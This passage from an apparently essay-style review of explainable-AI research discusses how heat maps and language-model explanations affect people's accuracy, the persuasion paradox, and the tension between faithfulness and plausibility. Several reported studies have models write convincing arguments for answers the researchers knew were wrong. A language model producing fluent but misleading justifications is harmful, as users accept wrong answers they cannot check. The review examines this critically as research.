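Part of the trouble was errors in the answer key. Five participants objected to the feedback, so one of the researchers reread 29 cases and sided with the participant against the official label in 11. With the new labels, participants' score on the 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The check changed labels only in the participants' favour, so 79.4% is probably too high. But if around a third of the model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key, the main experiment has the same problem. When participants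 and the model were both marked wrong in that experiment, they agreed at least 80% of the time. Some of those participants may have been right, while others may have been like Ruth or Omar.

The comments from this experiment are more encouraging. About half described the highlights as useful for finding the relevant clause, even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This suggests presenting highlights as a search aid, not as a justification for the answer.

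The researchers estimate that perfect selection would give a joint score of 92.6% and cut the reading time for the whole test set from 123 hours to 14. The time saving is attractive, but the accuracy figure is a poor argument for involving people, because with perfect selection, choosing at random between the two remaining labels would give about 94% without any reading.

### What a stronger model changes

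Flan-T5-3B was already small in 2024, and today's language models are far more capable. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues accept that some of their four datasets may become unsuitable as models improve. If a new model judged 99% of the contracts correctly and people corrected 26.9% of its mistakes, they would lower overall accuracy by changing more than about one in 370 of its right answers to wrong ones. A hurried paralegal could improve on such a model only if the explanations were extraordinarily good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

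The remaining mistakes would probably include many on contracts that lawyers disagree about, where the answer key is least reliable. A stronger model might also be better at deciding which contracts to pass on, so the failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence of what is possible now. Law or ethics may still require a person to make the final decision even when the model is more accurate, as Bansal and colleagues point out.

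Similarly, in medicine, language models often diagnose as well as physicians, but researchers have mostly neglected how the models' explanations affect physicians' decisions, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*.

### When the person and the model are equally good

People in the contract study may have had little chance to improve on the model's performance, because the model was better at the task than they were. Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem in an earlier study by measuring how well people did and then selecting questions on which the AI system was about as accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

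This time the teams beat both the person and the AI system in every condition. But explanations didn't make teams significantly more accurate than showing the system's confidence alone. They often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The researchers also tried explaining a second possible answer whenever the system was unsure, to make people pause, but team accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

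A highlight can only help if it contains something the reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. When people judged whether a review was positive, the explanations gave them almost no new information, presumably because anyone can see that "horrible" is negative. All three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions about which reviews were fake, a task they do barely better than chance.

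Heat maps can help experts as well. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared experts who had an unexplained AI system with experts who also saw heat maps over images. In a manufacturing task, the heat maps cut the median error rate to a fifth. A plausible reason is that a factory worker can see whether there is a defect at the coloured spot. A contract reviewer, however, still has to interpret a highlighted clause.

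### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors can look at the coloured spot too, but this didn't protect them from biased AI predictions in a 2023 trial in the medical journal JAMA. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers had made the model systematically biased in three of the six AI cases. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

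| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

*Compared with 73.0% accuracy without AI.*

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect or even done some harm, and even the upper end is well short of a full recovery. Regulators had called for explanations so that clinicians could catch a model's errors. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

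The trial used written cases, whereas clinicians in practice can examine the patient and order more tests. But it provides more evidence about dangerous errors than the contract study, because it deliberately included them for every participant instead of relying on the occasional mistakes of a fairly accurate model.

A smaller experiment found that heat maps added little when the model's predictions already helped. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI system's prediction. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

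### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people chose correctly in a classification task. Haag expressed each difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

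An AI system with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, and by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of help without explanations. If scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations would raise the average score from 70% to 70.9%.

Even this average may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored parts of the input, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

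An average near zero can combine the factory's large gain with losses elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that explanations never matter. Haag also had to leave out studies that gave people the explanation after the task, to teach them something for next time.

Explanations may help people work with AI more when they also get feedback to learn from. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI help do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the studies had a condition that gave people the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback,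 they performed 0.30 better, although the interval for that estimate, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Participants in the contract study received both explanations and feedback, but still did much worse than the model. However, they had only six contracts to learn from, and errors in the answer key made some of the feedback misleading.

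It may be better not to show people the AI system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with explanations to combining separate judgements by people and the AI system. Combining judgements was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, it raised accuracy by three percentage points, while adding explanations to the advice did not help. The method did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements added little.

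## Fluent explanations and the detection of mistakes

The contract reviewers who saw highlighted words caught few of the model's errors, but the highlights came with no argument for the model's answers. A language model can generate a few fluent sentences in support of its answer, even when the answer is wrong. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still notice the AI's mistakes after reading such a defence.

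Some participants solved RAVEN puzzles, which show a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill the gap. Others answered four-option questions about short written arguments, taken from the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. The researchers called this the persuasion paradox, because people became surer without becoming more accurate. The averages combine text explanations by the language model Claude 3.7 with heat maps over the shapes, so the extra confidence may not come from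 fluent writing.

### Thirteen corrections against thirty

In the main experiment, 100 people in five groups worked on ten puzzles each. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer by itself, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with the probability that the AI assigned to each of the eight options. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. The experiment with law-test questions had the same ratio of right to wrong AI answers, with 80 participants in four groups. No group worked alone, and explanations by human experts replaced the heat maps.

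| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test | Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
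| Law test | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

*From Cohen and colleagues. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.*

People who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 53.5% right, and those who also saw a heat map got 55.0%.

The first version of the paper concluded from the puzzles that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors". People made 13 corrections out of 80 with explanations and 30 out of 80 with probabilities. But the probabilities may have increased corrections without the explanations reducing them. A list of probabilities shows people that the AI is unsure and what its second choice is, which is a good candidate when the first is wrong. People with explanations were slightly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answer, so the explanations did no visible harm to accuracy.

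The two groups also worked on different puzzles. The explanation group saw answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probability group saw answers by DCNet, a neural network that scores the eight options. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group so that six answers were right and four were wrong. The comparison therefore uses four mistakes by Claude and four by DCNet. If the puzzles Claude got wrong were also harder for people, the gap could appear even if the explanations had no effect.

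The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. The first version reported *p* < 0.001 for differences in correction rates between the conditions, but it gave the same test statistic for correction rates as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The revised version reports *p* = 0.055, meaning that if the displays made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18. This suggests that explanations hide errors, but it is too weak to support a firm claim that they do.

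The revised paper has a new title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and a new subtitle, "Different Strategies for Different Tasks". According to the old subtitle, explanations "fail to improve" the performance of people working with AI. The paper's best score on the puzzles, 69.5%, came from a rule that accepted DCNet's answer when its first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The first version counted this rule as a separate group in the statistical tests, although it reused the answers of the 20 people in the probability group. The revision is more cautious and presents the rule only as a benchmark.

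The new title fits the data better. On the law test, people who read the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI. Their advantage in overall accuracy is large and statistically clear. The increase in corrections is less certain, because the revised paper still gives the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy in this experiment.

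In these two experiments, people were most accurate with the display they trusted most. This was the probabilities on the puzzles (average trust rating 4.54 out of 5) and the language model's explanations on the law test (4.45). The first version, however, also described ratings of trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how people think about them. Readers have to turn an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, while an explanation of a verbal argument is already in words. That may be true, but the explanations also differed in another way. For the law test, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about every option. Readers apparently saw a comment on the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one, so they could compare the two. Arguments for and against an answer also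 seemed to help people in the study by Palod and colleagues.

Probabilities helped people little on the law test because they were just numbers that ChatGPT-5 wrote when asked for them. It usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not the answer was right.

### Telling a model which answer to defend

A model may justify some of its own mistakes badly, so several researchers told a model which answer to justify and measured how convincing its explanation was.

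In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 common-sense questions and asked models to convince an audience that a wrong option was definitely correct. For the question "What does the government sometimes have too much of?", GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble", on the grounds that governments face many conflicts and challenges. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

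Only GPT-4's explanations raised the ratings much, and even that increase should be interpreted cautiously. The ratings given before any explanation should not have depended on which model would write it, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider spread than any of the increases. The researchers had also picked wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the official ones. For example, "trouble" is a plausible answer for something a government can have too much of.

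Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also included right answers, so they could see whether people still told right answers from wrong ones. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People then rated one answer at a time from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

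| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

*Average ratings, calculated from the results of Palta and colleagues for two sets of questions.*

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between how likely right and wrong answers seemed. Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely but, surprisingly, made right answers seem less likely. In one example, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, GPT-4o argues at some length that a bedroom is a private space. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it is open to doubt.

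The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, whose participants may have used the ends of the scale more freely. That could explain part of the narrowing, but not all of it, because arguments against wrong answers pushed those answers' ratings further down, away from the middle. Right answers were still rated well above wrong ones on average. People never had to choose between the two, so the ratings don't show how many would have picked the wrong answer because of an argument.

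Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied harder material in *When AI Persuades*. They showed each of 205 people 40 questions from a benchmark that covers subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Every question came with an answer and an explanation, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

In about 65% of cases, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their trust in these cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Trust in right and wrong answers was nearly identical only in these cases, although the paper's summary describes it as nearly identical in general. When people said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, it was 3.69 for wrong answers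 and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

The way Fan and colleagues sorted the cases may have produced some of the similarity. Participants gave their reasons after reading everything, and anyone who spotted a mistake would probably have credited their own knowledge. The cases in which people credited the explanation would therefore include few spotted mistakes. And because every answer had an explanation, the study doesn't measure how much people would have trusted the same wrong answers without one. Its results by difficulty are more useful, and suggest that people are most vulnerable to a persuasive explanation when they can't check the answer themselves.

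Herrewijnen and colleagues cite all three studies as evidence that self-explanations persuade people even when the model is wrong. But the researchers in those studies chose the answers and told the models to support them, so the explanations were not strictly self-explanations. The studies show what a model can write on request, which matters if somebody wants to mislead users. They don't measure how convincing a model is when it makes a mistake of its own. In the law-test experiment the mistakes were ChatGPT-5's own, and people who read its explanations still did better than people who read none.

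### Bogus reasons for Eurovision results

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, seem to have found the opposite of persuasion. They asked 80 people whether old songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had finished first or last. Participants judged ten songs after reading the lyrics and hearing 20 seconds of each. They then saw an AI system's predictions and could change their answers.

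The system didn't exist, and the researchers generated its predictions so that half were wrong and it disagreed with each participant on nearly half of the songs. Half of the participants also saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to any model. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT explain why that line had influenced the prediction most. According to one explanation, a line about it being "too late" suggested determination and would appeal to a wide audience.

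Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. A difference of three people could easily be chance, and the researchers found no statistical difference. When the AI disagreed with participants, both groups switched to its answer 8% of the time on average.

The groups also differed before anyone saw a prediction. People in the explanation group got 70% of the songs right, compared with 63% in the other group, and three of them knew several of the songs, so the explanation group had less reason to change its answers.

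Spillner and colleagues therefore give no good evidence that bogus explanations make people more careful. They do show that a plausible reason isn't enough to change people's minds when they have already committed to an answer and feel able to judge. This fits Fan and colleagues' results on easy questions and on people who used their own knowledge. It also fits the puzzle results, where people solved only about a third alone and gained a lot from the AI's answer.

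Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had only the lyrics and a few facts about the song. Nobody pointed this out, and most of the 23 people who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. People with explanations also reported slightly more trust in the system, although only 31 participants answered that questionnaire. People can therefore say they trust a system without following its advice.

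### Should explanations aim to be plausible?

Developers often choose explanation methods because the results look sensible, as 32% did in one study of 25 machine learning practitioners. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite this figure in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* and argue that plausibility should not be a goal. Their main concern is misleading explanations, by which they mean plausible explanations of wrong answers. A method that makes all explanations more plausible also makes explanations of wrong answers more plausible.

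Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in a single answer from trust in the whole system. A plausible explanation raises trust in the answer, but a user who later discovers that the answer was wrong may lose trust in the system. Jin and colleagues base this argument on theories about how trust develops in relationships, and did not measure the effect.

Their other argument is mathematical. Besides the theorem about the limits of convincing explanations, they prove a second one, which gives the conditions under which people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. Let *t* be the chance that the person accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. If people do as well as usual on the answers they reject, then

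team accuracy = *a* × *t* + *h* × [*a* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)]

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Right answers accepted (*t*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 90% | 40% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 83% |

In the second row, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In the third row, more persuasive explanations convince people of every right answer but also of twice as many wrong ones, and the team is less accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore want designers to make explanations plausible when the answer is right and implausible when it is wrong. The explanations for the law test came closer to this goal, since readers accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. A fluent explanation can therefore meet the standard proposed by these critics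 of plausibility.

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) appear to take the opposite view, concluding that developers could aim for both faithfulness and plausibility at once. They applied six feature attribution methods to two language models that classified film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup posts. Shapley values and LIME did best overall on erasure tests of faithfulness. To measure plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of the words with a ranking by GPT-4, which stood in for a human expert. The same two methods shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the reviews and requests.

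An overlap of 60% is not far above chance. The reviews and requests averaged between seven and nine words, so two random choices of four words would already share about half. Over the full rankings, the methods agreed only weakly with GPT-4. No reader judged whether the explanations were convincing, although the researchers checked GPT-4's rankings against one specialist's on a sample of the texts and found that they agreed well.

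GPT-4's own choices of words did surprisingly well on faithfulness. It picked words from the newsgroup posts without access to the classifier's workings, and removing them from the input of one of the models gave a comprehensiveness of 0.58. The two gradient methods, which do use those workings, scored 0.22 and 0.27. Presumably the classifier relied mostly on the words a sensible reader would pick. An accurate heat map of such a classifier will look plausible even if nobody tries to make it so. Don's classifier, by contrast, relies on a full stop.

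*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also found that models with more faithful written explanations tended to write more plausible ones, as judged by GPT-4o. Larger models did better on both. The paper measured faithfulness with activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers inside a running model and records how the output changes. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. The correlation is also between different models, so it doesn't show that training one model to sound more convincing would make its explanations more faithful.

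These findings conflict with the position of Jin and colleagues much less than the titles suggest. Jin and colleagues assume that explanations are already reasonably faithful, and object to also selecting them for plausibility. A method that scores well on both doesn't resolve their objection, because an explanation can be faithful and plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels "The food was not terrible at all" as negative and its heat map highlights "terrible". The map may accurately show which word the classifier relied on, and a hurried reader will still accept the wrong label.

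The main disagreement is over what developers should do. Aiming for both properties does no harm while a model reasons as people expect. When it doesn't, the two aims conflict, as they did when training on human highlights led a selector to hide "Iran". Even a choice between accurate explanations can mislead. A one-word explanation of Don's review could name "Great" or the full stop, both of which affected the output. A developer who always picked the more plausible one would never show the manager the full stop. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue".

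That objection is weaker when the reader doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that how an explanation is used should determine which of the two properties matters more. Valid steps are enough to explain the price of 16 glasses, but someone refused a loan needs to know how the model reached that decision. They also warn that current language models already favour plausibility because of how developers train them, so plausibility rarely needs more work.

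Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat a model's explanation as an argument to evaluate. A medical system, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This proposal is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because a doctor can check an argument about a patient's symptoms without knowing whether it matches the model's reasoning. Their claim that plausibility depends on the reader is more convincing. Technical vocabulary may persuade a patient to accept an explanation that a doctor can see is flawed, so laypeople's ratings are weak evidence of how experts would react.

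Evidence is mixed on whether showing people arguments for both sides helps them judge answers. It seemed to help on exam problems that most participants couldn't have solved themselves. But on the common-sense questions of Palta and colleagues, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after seeing both arguments than after seeing none, perhaps because they already knew the answers and the arguments gave them reasons for doubt.

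## The argument for working with human-computer interaction research

Better tests of faithfulness would not have helped the people who overrated long words in a heat map, or a manager who takes a dark full stop for a display glitch. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use and understand computer systems, and designs systems accordingly. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, call explainability at least as much an HCI problem as an AI problem. Combined with the results on readers and decisions, their view leads to this argument:

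1. An explanation gives people good reason to trust a decision only if it is faithful, they understand it and they make sound use of it.
2. Computational tests can check only whether it is faithful.
3. HCI researchers have methods for checking how people understand and use it.
4. Explanation methods therefore can't support trust in decisions until AI and HCI researchers develop them together.

The premises establish at most that somebody has to test explanations on people, so they don't fully support the conclusion. AI researchers can borrow the methods for such tests, as several did in the heat map experiments. Joint development is necessary only if AI researchers also need users before the testing stage, for example to decide what an explanation should include.

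### Trusting an answer and trusting a procedure

Trust does not always need a faithful explanation. People trust pocket calculators without an explanation because calculators have a long record of being right. An explanation can also support an answer without describing how the model reached it. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended this view at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a meeting centre for computer scientists in Germany. According to the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), Clark defines an explanation as a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid. His group has a language model write such an argument and then asks the model whether it believes each fact and step. If the conclusion turns out to be wrong, a person can look for the faulty fact or step.

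This kind of argument is enough for a calculation of the price of 16 glasses, but not for a decision to refuse a loan. The premise therefore holds for trust in a procedure, but only sometimes for trust in an answer.

Understanding is harder to do without. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) describe what can happen when an explanation contradicts a reader's beliefs about language. If the explanation is faithful, readers may change their minds or invent a reason to dismiss it. If it is unfaithful, readers who believe it end up with a false picture, while sceptical readers learn nothing but aren't misled. This is a thought experiment without data, but it is a good description of the manager who blames the display for the dark full stop. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also require explanations to be complete, which no explanation simpler than the model can be.

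### Scores without readers

A computational test could assess how useful an explanation is to readers if its score reliably predicted what people get out of the explanation. Schuff (2024) examined this in a doctoral thesis, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, for HotpotQA, a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and mark the sentences that support the answer. The main score, joint-F1, measures how well the answer and the marked sentences match those chosen by human annotators.

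In one example, the system is asked for the area of the desert surrounding the town of Ghanzi and correctly answers 900,000 km². It marks a sentence saying that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari Desert and another giving the area of Ghanzi, but leaves out the sentence with the area of the Kalahari. It marked one of the two sentences it needed and one it didn't need, so it scores 0.5. A reader who checks the answer against the marked sentences will find the area of Ghanzi but not the area of the desert.

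Schuff had 75 crowdworkers rate 15 systems, with five people per system and 25 questions per person. Ten of the systems were real entries in the ranking, and Schuff constructed the other five, for example by combining right answers with random sentences. Most correlations between the automatic scores and people's ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the systems.

| System | Joint-F1 | Answer found in marked sentences | Usability rating |
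|---|---|---|---|
| Best real system | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| S2G-large, another real system | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Right answers, every sentence marked | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Right answers, annotators' sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Right answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

*Selected systems, from Schuff.*

Random sentences score low on both joint-F1 and people's ratings, but the two measures agree on little else here. The annotators' own sentences get a perfect joint-F1 score, yet eight systems had higher usability ratings. With five raters per system, the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The system that marked every sentence is stronger evidence, because its joint-F1 score is far below that of the annotators' sentences, but people rated the two about the same.

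That comparison also casts doubt on the ratings. Marking every sentence of ten articles explains nothing, so a usability rating of 0.86 suggests that people were judging the whole system, including its correct answers. The score in the middle column, which Schuff proposed as an improvement, does no better with S2G-large. It had done well in an earlier trial with 40 people, where joint-F1 was higher for one system even though people judged answers correctly more often with the other. An automatic score therefore has to be validated in a study with people, and the result may not carry over to other systems.

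Replacing the readers with language models doesn't solve the problem either, since AI predictors gained far more from self-explanations than people did.

### How many papers include people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers and preprints on explainability. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

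The true share is probably much higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" directly before one from a short list that included "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not "study" or "participants". A paper whose abstract reports "a user study with 60 doctors" would count as having no human test unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The search also left out workshop papers and papers in other languages. The 18,254 papers include some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which specialists can check without a user study.

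Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. That is about 68 papers, more than half of Suh and colleagues' total of 128, from a much smaller pool. The 11% is rough, because they had a language model classify the papers and it agreed with them on only 88% of the 25 answers they checked. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from top AI conferences, one in five of which had tested on users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) screened titles and abstracts for user studies in medicine and still had 1,346 papers to read in full. The screeners kept doubtful cases, so many of these may not qualify, but even a tenth of them would exceed 128.

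Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share of papers with human tests at 7%. Such tests are clearly the exception, though "fewer than 1%" is too precise for this search. The papers they read provide firmer evidence. Of the 237 on-topic papers that mentioned some kind of human evaluation or feedback, 109 had not tested their method on anyone. Some of these had only compared the method's output with labels people had supplied earlier.

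Faithfulness gets more attention than users' understanding, but it often goes untested. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the papers claimed to test it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eight said they hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and only four had run a user study. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users.

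### Nurses, job applicants and a frog

HCI researchers start by finding out who needs an explanation and what for. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar discussed a classifier that screens job applicants. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the result, so they suggested a counterfactual, such as "with two more years of experience, you would have passed". A union or an ethics department wants to know whether the classifier uses protected attributes such as sex, so they suggested feature attribution. A developer who builds only a heat map, which is a form of feature attribution, has chosen to serve the union or ethics department over the applicant, perhaps without noticing.

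The next step is to study users' mental models, which need to be more detailed for some users than for others, just as a mechanic needs to understand a car more deeply than a driver does. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand. Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking how far people agree with a statement such as "I can predict how the model will behave", and actual understanding by having them make the predictions. Someone with high perceived understanding but low actual understanding is likely to rely on the system too much.

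The seminar's design for an intensive care unit shows how researchers could then test an explanation on its intended users. One bed is free, and a nurse must decide which of ten patients gets it. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI system's ranking and may change the decision. One group of nurses gets only the ranking. A second also sees what would have to change for patient B to rank above patient A, and a third sees which measurements put A ahead of B. The system is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers analyse its right and wrong recommendations separately.

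After making their decisions, the nurses may also predict how the system would rank new patients. The seminar made this step optional, which seems a mistake. If the explanations don't improve decisions, the predictions would help show whether the nurses misunderstood the explanations or understood them but couldn't use them. The contract study left a similar question open.

These plans have no results, but Ehsan and Riedl describe a finished project, in which they generated spoken-style reasons for an AI system playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Sixty people played the game and explained each move aloud, and the researchers trained a neural network on the more than 2,000 explanations to produce new ones. One version of the network saw only the small area around the frog that the AI player used, while the other saw the whole screen and so could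 give fuller reasons.

People who watched the frog and read both kinds of reason could tell the styles apart and generally preferred the detailed ones. They also described what gave them confidence, such as signs of planning ahead. A developer could hardly have learned this from a deletion test. But the researchers had expected the detailed version to use information that the AI player didn't consider. It might say that the frog moved because of a distant log that played no part in the decision. Ehsan and Riedl openly gave up an accurate account of the decision for speed and accessibility. Their project shows that a careful study of users can lead designers towards a less faithful explanation.

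User studies can also measure the wrong thing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality or correctness. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 human tests had asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others had compared the new method with an obviously worse one, and 13 papers didn't report how many people took part. HCI has methods for testing understanding and use, but a user study is of little value unless it includes them. Satisfaction and trust are also the wrong goals for some systems. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that a tool for detecting fake news, or one that decides which scans radiologists read first, might do better to encourage reasonable scepticism.

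### A perfect score with a false map

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more basic objection. They imagine a heat map that helps users by marking content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong.

Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 80. Another user thinks that no sensible model would rely on commas, so she reverses the answer whenever the heat map marks punctuation. If the map marks punctuation on exactly the 20 wrong answers, she scores 100. In a study that measured only decisions, this heat map would get the best possible result.

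But the map contains no information about how the model reached its answers. If it marks "delivery" and "Tuesday" in a customer's complaint, a random number generator picked those words. A developer who trusted the map would conclude that punctuation had caused the 20 errors. She might then remove all punctuation from the training data, with no reason to expect this to fix the errors.

A perfect map of this kind is unrealistic, since whoever made it would already have to know which answers were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that any correlation between plausible explanations and right answers will improve users' performance, but whether it does depends on what the users do.

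| Right answers with an odd-looking map | Wrong answers with an odd-looking map | Score if the user reverses all of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| 8 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 87 |
| 16 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |

In the last row, odd-looking maps are more common among wrong answers (50%) than among right ones (20%). But by reversing every answer with an odd-looking map, the user corrects ten wrong answers and spoils 16 right ones, so she scores 74, below the model's 80. If she worked out those 26 cases herself and got them all right, she would score 90. The correlation is therefore useful to someone who treats an odd map as a reason to check the answer.

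Something similar may happen with real explanations. If DeepSeek-R1 does write more confusingly about problems it gets wrong, confusing reasoning text is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, even if the text describes everything the model did inaccurately.

### Two kinds of test

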